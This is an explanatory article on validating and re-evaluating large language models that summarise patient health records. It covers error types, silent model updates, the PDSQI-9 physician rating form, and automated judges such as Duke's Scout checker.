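# Language models that summarise patient records: validation before rollout and re-evaluation when models or clinical notes change

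## How a record summary is produced, how it fails and what can change

Hospitals use large language models to condense a patient's electronic health record (EHR) into a short summary for a clinician. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and generates new text in response to an instruction. The summary may prepare a doctor for an appointment, brief a nurse at the start of a shift, or accompany a patient from one hospital to another. A hospital can check a sample of summaries against the records before giving staff the tool, but the result may no longer hold if the supplier replaces the model, the hospital rewrites the instructions, or clinicians change how they write their notes. Any of these changes can make the summaries better or worse, often unintentionally.

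Summaries are in demand because patient records are long. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes on file when adults arrived at the emergency departments of one Wisconsin health system. In 2006, the first year of the electronic record there, the median was 5 notes and about 1,700 words. By 2022 it was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Some of that growth occurred because the electronic record started out almost empty, but the records are still long for an emergency doctor who takes three new patients an hour. The counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports, and everything from other hospitals.

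Estimates of the time doctors spend reading charts vary. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, cite a 2017 source for a figure of nearly 80 minutes a day in outpatient care, but report an average of 3.4 minutes a visit at their own institution, NYU Langone Health in New York. At that rate, 80 minutes would cover about 23 visits. An older study of about 100 million patient encounters, reported in Medical Economics' *Physicians spend 16 minutes using EHR per patient encounter*, implies a little over five minutes per encounter. The time has also been growing, at least for academic physicians. The American Medical Association's *Why academic physicians are still “tethered” to the EHR* reports a rise of 7.2 minutes, or 13%, per eight hours of scheduled appointments.

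*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 61% of US hospitals used generative AI inside the electronic record in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The estimate is based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to a survey that ran from April to October 2025. The paper's headline figure of 77% also counts tools outside the record, so it is not comparable with the 2024 figure. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise charts for handovers between nurses, and 26% used it to summarise charts when a patient arrived from another care setting. The survey had no separate question about the summaries doctors read before appointments.

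### From record to summary

The language model is only one part of a summariser, the whole system that produces a summary. The other parts are data retrieval, selection of notes, the prompt and the display. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system that Stanford Medicine built for its own staff, in which these parts are easy to tell apart.

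Software first retrieves the patient's notes, results and orders from the hospital's databases. At Stanford, most of the data arrive in a standard health data exchange format, but referral records and organ transplant information come in other formats and need separate handling. If retrieval misses a document, later steps cannot recover it.

The system then selects what to pass to the model, for instance by date, type of encounter or place of visit. It does this partly because each model has a maximum input, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The median Wisconsin chart of 2022 had 98,308 tokens, and a quarter of the charts had more than 279,000. GPT-4 Turbo, which Patterson and colleagues gave as an example in their 2024 paper, accepted up to 128,000. Newer models accept more, but hospitals still pay for what they send. When a record is too long for the model, ChatEHR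 splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel, so a statement and its later correction can end up in different chunks.

The model generates the summary from the selected notes and a prompt, the written instruction that sets the summary's content and form. For an ear, nose and throat clinic, Stanford's team asked for symptoms, medications, imaging results and the reasons for referral from one year of notes. ChatEHR picks a model according to the length of the input, so summaries for two patients on the same morning may come from different models. Even a single model can word its output differently when given the same input twice.

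How a summary is displayed matters. The tool at NYU Langone, made by the record-system company Epic, shows its summary when the clinician opens the chart before a visit, with references to the underlying notes. In the last step, some clinicians will check the notes, while others will rely on the summary alone. Relying on it alone leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors.

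### Three kinds of error

In this invented example, a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. For years she took apixaban, an anticoagulant, which hinders clotting and so makes bleeding more likely. On 3 March, after a stomach bleed, her cardiologist stopped the drug and recorded the decision in a clinic note. About forty older notes list apixaban as a current medication. A week later she sees a different doctor, whose screen shows a one-line summary. A good summary would read "Atrial fibrillation; off apixaban since 3 March after a stomach bleed."

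Suppose the line is instead "Atrial fibrillation, on apixaban." This is an inaccuracy, a statement that contradicts the source record. The source record is the notes, results and orders that the system summarises and that a reviewer uses to check the summary. A doctor who trusts this line may renew the prescription.

Or suppose the line is correct up to the stomach bleed but then adds "endoscopy due on Friday", although no note, order or appointment mentions an endoscopy. This is a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the source record. It may lead the doctor to leave the follow-up to colleagues who know nothing about it.

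Shah and colleagues class both errors as unsupported claims, but the two should be kept apart because they point to different faults. The "on apixaban" claim is based on forty old notes, while the endoscopy has no basis in the record. Studies also differ in how they use these terms. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which covers discharge instructions for patients, defines hallucination as clinical information that is neither present in a reference text nor entailed by it, which is broad enough to include contradictions. Two studies may therefore use the same name for error rates that count different things.

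The third kind of error, omission, is harder to catch. An omission is clinically important information that is in the source record but missing from the summary. For example, "Atrial fibrillation, heart rate steady on bisoprolol" may be true in every word, but it leaves out the bleed and the stopped drug. Patients with atrial fibrillation often need an anticoagulant, so a doctor who sees none on the screen and does not know about the bleed might well start one. A reviewer who checks each statement in the summary will pass this line, and so will an automated judge (a language model that scores or checks another model's output) if it works the same way. To find the omission, someone has to start from the record and ask what belonged in the summary. The answer depends partly on the reader, since a surgeon needs to know about the bleed more urgently than an optician does.

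The errors a reviewer finds also depend on which notes the summary is checked against. If the selection step dropped the note of 3 March, "on apixaban" agrees with everything the model received, and a reviewer will find the dangerous error only by opening the full record. An error rate therefore means little unless we know whether reviewers used the selected notes or the full record.

### Four sources of change

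Suppose the summariser wrote the correct line for this patient when the hospital tested it, but some months later it writes "on apixaban" for a patient just like her. At least four things could have caused this.

The model may have changed. A model update is any replacement or revision of the underlying language model, announced or not. Given the same prompt and notes, the new version might reproduce the drug status that appears most often in the record, while the old version reproduced the most recent one.

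Somebody may also change the prompt or the settings. A team that wants shorter summaries might limit the selection to discharge summaries and primary care notes, which would exclude the cardiologist's note. A small change of wording can have a similar effect. If "list changes in medication" becomes "list current medication", the summary no longer mentions the stopped drug, so an omission replaces the inaccuracy.

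The third possibility is a change in the data feed. For example, the cardiology department might adopt a new category for its clinic notes while the retrieval software still requests the old one. The software would then retrieve older cardiology notes but miss new ones, with no error message and a summary as fluent as before.

Finally, clinicians may over time change what they write, how much they write or where they record it, which is called documentation drift. Perhaps the cardiologist used to write "apixaban stopped" under its own heading and remove the drug from the medication list. Now an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, puts the decision in the middle of a long paragraph, and the drug stays on the medication list. This makes the summariser's task harder, even though the summariser itself has not changed.

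The doctor sees the same wrong line in all these cases, so the cause cannot be identified from the error alone. A hospital that has kept the notes from its original test can narrow the search by summarising them again. If repeated runs still produce the correct line, the model and the prompt are probably sound, and the fault is probably in the feed or the newer notes.

How much of this a hospital can see depends on who runs the summariser. NYU Langone used Epic's built-in tool. Its users could not see the exact version of the model, though Epic's documentation was consistent with GPT-4 Turbo. The hospital also could not edit the prompt and had to ask Epic for changes. Stanford writes its own prompts and chooses its own models. Most hospitals are probably closer to NYU Langone's position. Richwine and colleagues found that 67% of hospitals that use AI to write discharge summaries for patients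 relied solely on a tool from the developer of their record system.

Even a hospital that builds its own system usually rents the model from a provider. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes that materially affect what users get from an AI system but are not publicly disclosed. A provider can change the model without changing its name, because many names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of the model. Some providers also offer a dated identifier for one fixed version, which gives a hospital better protection. But the provider can still change the system around the model, including hidden instructions, safety filters, retrieval and the routing of requests, which Abraham and Bucknall distinguish from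 changes to the model itself.

The hospital mostly controls the data feed and the notes. Its staff can inspect both, while a vendor may not know that a cardiology department has a new template. But staff may not actually inspect them, since the people who redesign a template are rarely the people who look after the summariser. The vendor can also change the data feed without notice if the retrieval software is part of its product.

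### What a test result covers

A test result therefore applies only to one configuration of the summariser and one body of records. The example above shows why the configuration matters, and some invented numbers show why the records do too. Suppose a summariser makes a serious error in 2% of records without a recent change of medication and in 20% of records with one. In a clinic where 5% of patients have had such a change, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%. On a ward where 30% have had one, the same software has an error rate of 7.4%. A hospital that used the clinic's figure for its ward would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about two and a half.

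Hospitals can gather evidence at three stages. The first is testing before rollout, when reviewers run the summariser on existing records and compare each summary with its record. They can and should choose difficult cases on purpose, because a random sample may miss them. If one record in a hundred contains a recently stopped anticoagulant, a random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers can also keep the records and expert-approved answers as a reference set for repeated use. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that organisations block every model update until it passes such tests. That works only if the customer can refuse or delay an update, which is doubtful when the summariser is a feature of a vendor's product. Because the notes in a reference set don't change, testing on them cannot reveal that the live feed no longer includes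 notes from the cardiology clinic or that cardiologists now write differently.

Silent running comes closer to real conditions. The summariser works on the records of current patients and the hospital stores the output, but clinicians do not see it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this silent deployment and give clinical summaries as an example. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls it shadow deployment. Reviewers can look for factual errors, omissions and unsupported statements at no risk to patients. Because the data are live, they can also discover the missing cardiology notes if they open the full record. A hospital could also run a new model silently beside the old one before it switches. Silent running cannot show how clinicians behave once they can see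 the summaries.

That requires monitoring the summaries in use. Hospitals can record how often clinicians open them, what they correct and which errors they report. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a clinician who edits very little may have received an accurate text or may not have looked closely. The doctor who reads "on apixaban" has no reason to report an error until somebody opens the note of 3 March, and the doctor whose summary omits the bleed has even less reason. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of quality unless reviewers also regularly check a sample of summaries against the full records.

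## Physician rating of summaries before rollout: the PDSQI-9 instrument

Doctors who check summaries against records before rollout need a shared form. Otherwise one doctor may mark a summary down for a missing allergy and another for its length, and nobody can compare the marks with those for next year's version. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is one such form ("provider" is an American term for a clinician). Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, describe how they built and tested it. The team came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and its health system UW Health, the University of Colorado, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Epic, the company that makes NYU Langone's summary tool.

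### The nine attributes

The team started from the PDQI-9, an older form for rating notes that doctors write themselves. Raters score nine attributes from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of clinics for US veterans, lists the attributes as up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent.

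Croxford and colleagues kept seven of these. They dropped "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" and added one attribute for citations and one for stigmatising language.

| Attribute | What the rater judges | Scale | In the PDQI-9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Whether statements point to the right source notes | 1–5 | No |
| Accurate | Whether the summary is free of incorrect information | 1–5 | Yes |
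| Thorough | Whether it covers everything important | 1–5 | Yes |
| Useful | Whether the content is relevant to the clinician reading it | 1–5 | Yes |
| Organised | Whether the order and grouping make sense | 1–5 | Yes |
| Comprehensible | Whether the wording is clear | 1–5 | Yes |
| Succinct | Whether it is brief and free of repetition | 1–5 | Yes |
| Synthesised | Whether it connects findings instead of listing them, where the notes call for that | 1–5 | Yes |
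| Stigmatising language | Whether the summary contains any | Yes or no | No |

The team argued that a new form was needed because the existing ones often did not suit text from a language model and had not been validated on real-world data. The new citation item makes sense because a doctor can ask a colleague where a statement came from but can only check a machine's summary against the notes. The item on stigmatising language is also useful, since a summary can repeat a disparaging phrase from one old note where every later reader will see it. Clinicians, data scientists and technologists settled the wording by commenting on drafts in rounds, which the team calls a semi-Delphi process.

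Dropping the two older attributes probably does little harm. In the apixaban example, a summary that said "on apixaban" would lose marks for accuracy, and one that left out the stomach bleed would lose marks for thoroughness. But hallucinations and inaccuracies both lower the accuracy score, so a hospital that wants to tell them apart also needs to ask raters to write down the errors they find.

The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) still recommends the older form, the PDQI-9, for collecting human feedback on AI summaries for patients leaving hospital. A hospital that follows this advice will have no score for citations.

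### The test on 200 patients

For the validation study, the team drew on 1.8 million patient visits to UW Health between March and December 2023. *CU Researcher Introducing a New Standard for Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* (Lammert, 2025) reports that the team applied privacy filters and then chose 200 patients across 11 specialties. The material to summarise was the notes from each patient's three to five earlier encounters.

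The summaries came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3-8B. The team deliberately wrote some of the prompts to produce poor summaries, so that the study could test whether the form separates good summaries from bad ones.

Seven physicians trained on the form and then scored the summaries independently, completing 779 evaluations and answering 8,329 questions. The corpus contained 200 different summaries, so about four physicians rated each one on average. The paper's abstract and Lammert's article both give the mistaken impression that there were more than 750.

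Since the team fixed the notes in advance, the study tested the model and the prompt but not retrieval or selection.

### What the reliability figures mean

Cronbach's alpha measures how far the items on a form rise and fall together. For a form with *k* items, it is *k*/(*k* − 1) multiplied by one minus the ratio of the sum of the item variances to the variance of the total score. Alpha is zero if the items are unrelated, because the two variances are then equal, and one if the items all move in step. The PDSQI-9 had a high alpha of 0.879 (95% confidence interval 0.867 to 0.891). This may be because the items all measure aspects of quality, but it may also be, at least in part, because a doctor who dislikes a summary marks it down on everything.

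The intraclass correlation measures agreement between raters as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries rather than disagreement between the doctors. The reported value was also high, at 0.867, with a confidence interval of 0.867 to 0.868. That interval is implausibly narrow for 200 summaries, so it is not good evidence that the estimate is precise.

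A more important qualification is that the team used the version of the statistic for the average of several raters, which is steadier than a single rater's score. By the standard conversion formula, the reliability of a single rater is about 0.48 if the average covers seven doctors and about 0.62 if it covers four. The study's other measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.575, where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should therefore expect much noisier scores than the headline figure suggests.

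The version the team chose also treats the study's raters as the only ones of interest, as NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011) explains. The figure therefore does not guarantee that doctors elsewhere will agree as well, and a hospital should train its own raters and measure their agreement before it relies on them. The figure also ignores constant differences in strictness, so a doctor who scores every summary one point lower than the other raters does not reduce it. Such differences matter, though, if a hospital sets a pass mark of 4.

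Some disagreement between physicians is reasonable. "Even trained clinicians don't always agree on what's important in a summary," Yanjun Gao, who led the work at Colorado, told Lammert. The team accepted a 4 from one physician and a 5 from another, but regarded scores of 1 and 5 as a breakdown in consensus.

Factor analysis, the last of the three statistical checks, looks for groups of items whose scores move together. The team found four groups, which it named organisation, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together they explained 58% of the variance in the scores, and the rest was specific to single items or was noise. A hospital should therefore be wary of adding the nine scores into one total, because a model update that makes summaries better organised but slightly less accurate could leave the total unchanged.

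### Why the bad summaries flatter the form

The PDSQI-9 separated high-quality from low-quality summaries. But the worst summaries were bad because the team had asked for bad ones, and a doctor can spot a deliberately bad summary more easily than a subtle decline in quality.

The deliberate failures probably also raised the reliability figures by widening the range of quality. For example, if the quality of the summaries has a variance of 1 and the error in one doctor's score also has a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If removing the worst summaries reduces the variance in quality to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, although the doctors are as careful as before.

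That is roughly the position of a hospital comparing an old model with its replacement, since both will usually write decent summaries. The problem is worse because GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far stronger. Their mistakes are likely to be fewer and harder to notice, so the agreement figures may not apply to current models, although the form's questions still do.

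The study also excluded psychiatry notes. Yet *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, which tests an automated version of the form, lists psychiatry among the specialties for the same 200 summaries. Perhaps some of the summaries were for psychiatrists but drew on other departments' notes. Either way, the study is weak evidence about mental health records, where stigmatising language is a particular concern.

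Epic sells summaries and helped design the form that hospitals may use to judge them, which is a conflict of interest. This isn't a reason to discard the form, because the questions are public and any hospital can have its own doctors use them to rate summaries from Epic or anyone else.

### Longer notes, lower scores

Summaries of longer notes received lower scores for thoroughness, organisation and succinctness. Note length correlated weakly with succinctness (r = −0.200, p = 0.029) and organisation (r = −0.190, p = 0.037), accounting for about 4% of the variation in each score. Because several attributes were tested at once, these p-values are not strong evidence of a relationship.

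Still, one would expect scores to fall as notes get longer. A longer set of notes contains more facts to choose from, so the model has more chances to leave out something important. It usually also contains more repetition, which the model may copy, and more separate problems to put in order. The team took the result as evidence for the form's validity, reasoning that scores should fall when the task gets harder. The result does not prove that length itself lowers scores, because patients with longer notes may have more complicated illnesses.

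If the effect is real, summaries could get worse as clinicians' notes grow. We can't estimate by how much from this study, because the trend was weak and the inputs were short. The median input was 2,971 words, about a twentieth of the length of the median Wisconsin emergency chart of 2022. A hospital would do better to include some of its longest records in the test, log the length of every input and compare the scores for long and short records. It can then repeat the comparison if its notes get longer.

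### Good scores and serious errors

Doctors can agree on a rating even when a summary is unsafe. For example, seven physicians can all give a summary 4 out of 5 for accuracy when its one mistake is the dose of an anticoagulant. The validation study also did not follow what doctors did after reading a summary, so it contains no evidence about harm to patients.

A pilot at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston suggests how far scores and errors can diverge. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (Park, Sather and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which search software finds passages in scanned outside records and GPT-4o turns them into a patient history. In September 2025, surgeons and physician assistants rated 62 summaries on six of the nine PDSQI-9 attributes.

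The raters gave 84% of the summaries a 4 or 5 for accuracy, but only 55% scored that high for thoroughness. They reported errors in 25 cases, and two clinicians judged that 13 of these could affect treatment. One summary put the cancer in the wrong breast, and another failed to mention that a biopsy clip had moved. Only ten summaries received a low accuracy score, so at least three of the 13 cases had a high one. Many of the errors were omissions, which count against thoroughness, but a hospital that looked only at average accuracy (4.5 out of 5) would have missed them.

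An earlier check took more work but revealed more about where the system failed. Before the pilot, two specialists reviewed summaries of 50 charts item by item. Mammogram findings were complete in 92% of cases, but MRI findings were complete in only 44%. The system correctly identified outstanding tests for only five of the 12 patients who needed them. A developer can learn what to repair from results like these, but not from a thoroughness score of 3. After this check, the team changed the system so that it would always state the type of biopsy and clip.

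The pilot also supported including the citation item. Four summaries had no citations, and these cases clustered around a system update. Park and colleagues had not established the cause, but they treated the missing citations as a possible sign that the system's behaviour had changed. The older PDQI-9 has no item for recording this problem.

### The cost of a rating

One PDSQI-9 rating takes a physician about ten minutes. At that rate, the 779 evaluations in the validation study would have taken roughly 130 hours. A hospital would need about 33 hours of physicians' time to have 200 summaries rated once each, or about 67 hours with two raters per summary.

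Even that would leave the rate of rare errors uncertain. If doctors found no dangerous error in 200 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day, that rate would mean about 15 dangerous summaries a day.

In the JAMIA version of the paper, the team added that hospitals need validated instruments both before rollout and "as models and documentation practices evolve". A hospital can use the same form to rate each new version, but few will find 33 hours of physicians' time whenever a vendor replaces a model. A more realistic plan is a full rating before rollout and a smaller one after each change, using summaries of the kinds of records that caused problems the first time.

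### Testing whether a summary still supports a diagnosis

Another way to save doctors' time is to test whether a diagnosis can still be made from the summary. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a computer could still recognise heart failure when it read a summary instead of the full note. The diagnosis should become less reliable if the summary has lost something important.

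The study used 64,734 notes on 49,869 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research database of anonymised hospital records. It kept only the sections of each discharge summary that would have been available at admission, such as the medical history and the physical examination. Language models then wrote three kinds of summary. The "one-step" summaries came from a single prompt. For the "structured" summaries, four prompts each produced a sentence on one topic, and for the "distilled" summaries, a model condensed those sentences.

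The researchers next trained three language models to predict heart failure, once from the full notes and once from each kind of summary. They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with heart failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The averages over the three models were as follows.

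| Input | Average length | AUROC | Loss against full note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 words | 0.938 | – |
| One-step summary | 262 words | 0.927 | 1.2% |
| Structured summary | 195 words | 0.921 | 1.8% |
| Distilled summary | 87 words | 0.900 | 4.0% |

By the paper's word counts, the distilled summaries are about five times smaller than the notes, although the abstract gives the figure as about 20 times. The losses were also larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that gives more weight to false alarms, where the distilled summaries lost 7.7%. This measure matters because only 22% of the patients had heart failure.

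An automated judge gave the distilled summaries the best score for avoiding made-up facts, yet they were the worst basis for the diagnosis. Both results are possible because a short summary makes fewer statements that could be false but leaves out more. Two clinicians who compared summaries of 18 notes seemed to notice the loss, since they preferred the one-step version to the distilled one for relevance in nine of 12 comparisons. With so few comparisons, however, the preference could be due to chance.

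The method is well suited to repeated testing. Once a hospital has records with known diagnoses, it can test thousands of summaries after a model update without taking doctors away from patients to read them. The test does require computing time; training one prediction model took around a day on specialised chips.

The test may not measure what a hospital needs to know. It covers one diagnosis, and the admission notes contain the patient's medical history, so in many cases a summary probably needed only to keep the words "heart failure" to pass. If the patient who stopped apixaban after a bleed also had heart failure, a summary could keep that diagnosis and still list the wrong drugs. An average over thousands of patients would also hide a fault that affects only a few. A hospital could add tests for recently stopped drugs, allergies and outstanding results, but it would need records with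 reliable answers for each.

Oss Boll and colleagues also worked with one short note per patient, so their results do not show how well a summary preserves information scattered across hundreds of notes. The reader of the summaries was a model trained on thousands of summaries of the same type. A doctor seeing one for the first time may miss a clue that the model had learned to use.

### Cancer summaries at Guy's and St Thomas'

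At Guy's and St Thomas' in London, clinicians assessed summaries in the software where they would eventually use them. Cancer patients record their symptoms, medication, weight, temperature, mood and diary entries between appointments in an app made by the company Careology, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarises these entries for the clinical team. Because the input is not a hospital record, the evaluation provides little evidence about summaries of long charts. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), who reported the evaluation in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, all work for Careology.

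The nineteen participants included oncology nurses, physiotherapists and a dermatology oncologist. They opened a patient's profile, read the summary, reviewed the data themselves and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity, clinical relevance, faithfulness and freedom from bias. They also described any omissions, factual errors or unsafe statements and said whether they would trust the summary in practice.

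For every criterion except perhaps clarity, more than three-quarters of the ratings were 4 or 5, and no criterion received a 1 or 2. The written comments were less positive. When a participant reported a dosing error, the overall quality score fell to 2. Careology investigated and found that the model had never received the medication information the clinician expected. Some of the lowest ratings came with comments about outdated data, which had a similar explanation: the screen did not show which period the summary covered.

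One fault was in the data feed and the other was in the display, so neither was in the model's writing. The participants found them because they judged the summary as part of a working product.

Ahmad and colleagues also had a model from Mistral score 103 summaries. The summaries averaged 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness to the data and 0.86 for completeness, with some scoring zero. Staff read the summaries with low completeness scores and found that most had lost marks for following the prompt's instruction not to repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. Longer summaries tended to score higher for completeness (correlations of 0.39 to 0.44) but not for faithfulness. This fits the DistillNote result, in which shorter summaries lost useful information even when they contained fewer invented details.

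Because the clinicians and the automated judge used different criteria, the evaluation does not show how often they would have agreed. Careology then revised the prompt, updated the models and began to display the source data beside each summary, so the clinicians' ratings apply to an earlier version. Careology planned a second round with clinical experts before launch.

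## Software that checks summaries: the Duke Scout pilot and other automated judges

Doctors at a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day can check only a few of them. An automated judge can check them all, which makes it attractive for routine monitoring. But staff can act on its verdicts only if enough of them are correct, and a pilot at Duke Health in North Carolina suggests that this is harder to achieve than the usual accuracy figures imply.

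### Checking a summary fact by fact

Automated judges commonly compare each fact in a summary with the patient's record. VeriFact, a method from 2025, works this way. Duke adapted it to check Scout, an assistant that its own staff built to answer clinicians' questions about a patient. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

The software first splits a summary into separate statements. For example, "Atrial fibrillation; off apixaban since 3 March after a stomach bleed; endoscopy due on Friday" becomes four statements: the patient has atrial fibrillation, she stopped apixaban on 3 March, the reason was a stomach bleed, and she is due an endoscopy on Friday. The software then gathers the passages of the source record that are relevant to each statement. Scout attaches citations to what it writes, so Duke's judge starts with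 the cited passages.

Next, a language model (GPT-4.1 at Duke) checks whether the passages support the statement. If they don't, Duke's judge checks the statement again against the full text of the relevant documents. A second prompt sorts the statements that fail both times into hallucinations and inaccuracies, and rates the harm they could do from 1 (none) to 5 (death). Finally, the software counts the failures. In this example, it should find three supported statements and one hallucination (the endoscopy).

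Any of these steps can go wrong. If retrieval misses the note of 3 March, the true statement about apixaban looks invented. Under Duke's prompt, the judge must also reject facts that follow only with outside knowledge, so it might reject "anticoagulant stopped" where the note names only apixaban. The procedure can also be too lenient, because a statement that passes the first comparison skips the second. "On apixaban" could therefore pass with a citation to one of the forty old notes.

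The method starts from the summary, so it is poor at finding omissions. To find them, a judge has to split the record into facts, decide which ones matter and search for each in the summary. This takes far more computing because the record is usually many times longer than the summary. Deciding which facts matter also requires clinical judgement, while checking whether the record supports a statement mostly means comparing two texts.

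### The Scout trial and pilot

Scout does more than summarise, but 54% of the requests in the pilot were for summaries or other broad reviews of the chart.

The randomised trial had 20 participants, including doctors, nurses and transplant coordinators, from seven specialties. Each participant filled in a template for each of ten patients, such as the treatment history a cancer team needs before discussing a case. They used Scout for five patients and the ordinary electronic record for the other five, in random order. That made 200 cases but only 70 different patients, because everyone in a specialty worked on the same ten. Senior physicians then scored the templates from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool the participant had used.

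With Scout, the average time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, and completeness rose from 7.39 to 8.23. Accuracy (8.08 without Scout, 8.28 with it) and relevance (8.50 and 8.55) hardly changed, and the results ruled out a loss of more than half a point on any of the three scores. Participants had instructions to verify Scout's answers before submitting them, so the scores describe clinicians working with Scout, not the accuracy of its unchecked answers. In each specialty, a single physician both wrote the cases and did the scoring.

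The pilot ran from 22 September to 31 December 2025, with 213 users and 6,641 queries. Users rated only 4.2% of the answers, and 62.5% of those ratings were a 4 or 5 out of 5. The team ran the automated judge on Scout's output for the 70 trial patients, not on the pilot's queries. The pilot therefore shows that staff wanted the tool but provides little evidence about how often it was wrong.

### What the judge got wrong

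The judge found 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies in the 70 outputs, and rated none as likely to cause moderate harm or worse. It found no errors in 47 outputs. The team then checked by hand all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients. The judge had passed 170 of these and flagged 17. The reviewers agreed with it on all 170, but found that the chart supported 11 of the 17 flagged claims. There may be fewer than six real errors among the rest, since the paper's main text describes two of them as factually correct but lacking a citation. An appendix appears to count those two separately.

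In several cases the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others it marked a fair rewording as an error or flagged the absence of information that nobody had asked for. In one explanation, the judge listed chronic periodontitis, a gum disease, among the diagnoses it could not verify and then among those the record confirmed.

The judge's labels were unreliable too. It labelled nine claims as hallucinations, but the reviewers found related content in the chart for every claim. The real errors included outdated information that later notes contradicted, as in the "on apixaban" example, and symptoms placed in the wrong category.

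The Duke judge matched the reviewers on 176 of 187 claims, or 94%, even though about two-thirds of its alarms were false. High agreement therefore doesn't show that most of a judge's alarms are correct. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of the same kind of fact-checking that reported 93.2% agreement between the judge and clinicians, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

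The judge detected all six errors in the hand-checked sample, but with so few errors, its true detection rate could be as low as about 61% at the usual 95% confidence level. The five outputs in the sample also seem unusual. They made up 7% of all outputs but contained a third of the flags, so the share of false alarms may have been different in the rest.

### Why false alarms dominate

False alarms are likely when true errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong statements and flags 2% of correct ones. Its results for every 1,000 statements checked depend on how many are wrong.

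| Wrong statements | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. A more accurate summariser makes fewer errors for the judge to find, but the number of correct statements the judge can wrongly flag hardly changes, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Hospitals should expect that share to grow as models improve, unless the judges' false-alarm rates also fall.

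The judge can still save time. In the middle row, a doctor finds nine of the ten errors by reading 29 flagged statements instead of all 1,000. But the number of flags is a bad estimate of the error rate, because the judge flags 29 statements when there are only ten errors.

The total number of flags is also a poor warning of change. If the summariser's errors double from 10 to 20 per 1,000 statements, the flags rise from 29 to 38. If the summariser stays the same but the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, the flags rise from 29 to 39. Someone watching only the total could not tell whether the summariser or the judge had got worse, so doctors need to review at least a sample of the flagged statements.

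### Judges that give marks

A judge can also fill in a rating form instead of checking single facts. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the PDSQI-9 team gave language models its form, the patient's notes, the summary and the specialty of the doctor who would read it. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with physicians on 40 test summaries. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed ten minutes. Rating 200 summaries once would therefore take o3-mini about 73 minutes and cost $10, compared with 33 hours for a physician.

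That comparison is somewhat generous, because the 0.818 comes from comparing the median of seven runs with the median of seven physicians. A hospital that wants similar reliability should budget for seven runs, or about $70. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.677, only just above 0.667, the rule-of-thumb minimum for tentative conclusions. The test summaries also came from the PDSQI-9 validation study, which included deliberately bad examples, so agreement was probably easier to reach than in ordinary use.

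The judge was also lenient. Its marks typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher, so with a pass mark of 4 it would accept some summaries that physicians would give a 3. The choice of judge model matters too. Physicians gave one summary a median of 2 for synthesis, and so did o3-mini, but GPT-4o gave it a 5.

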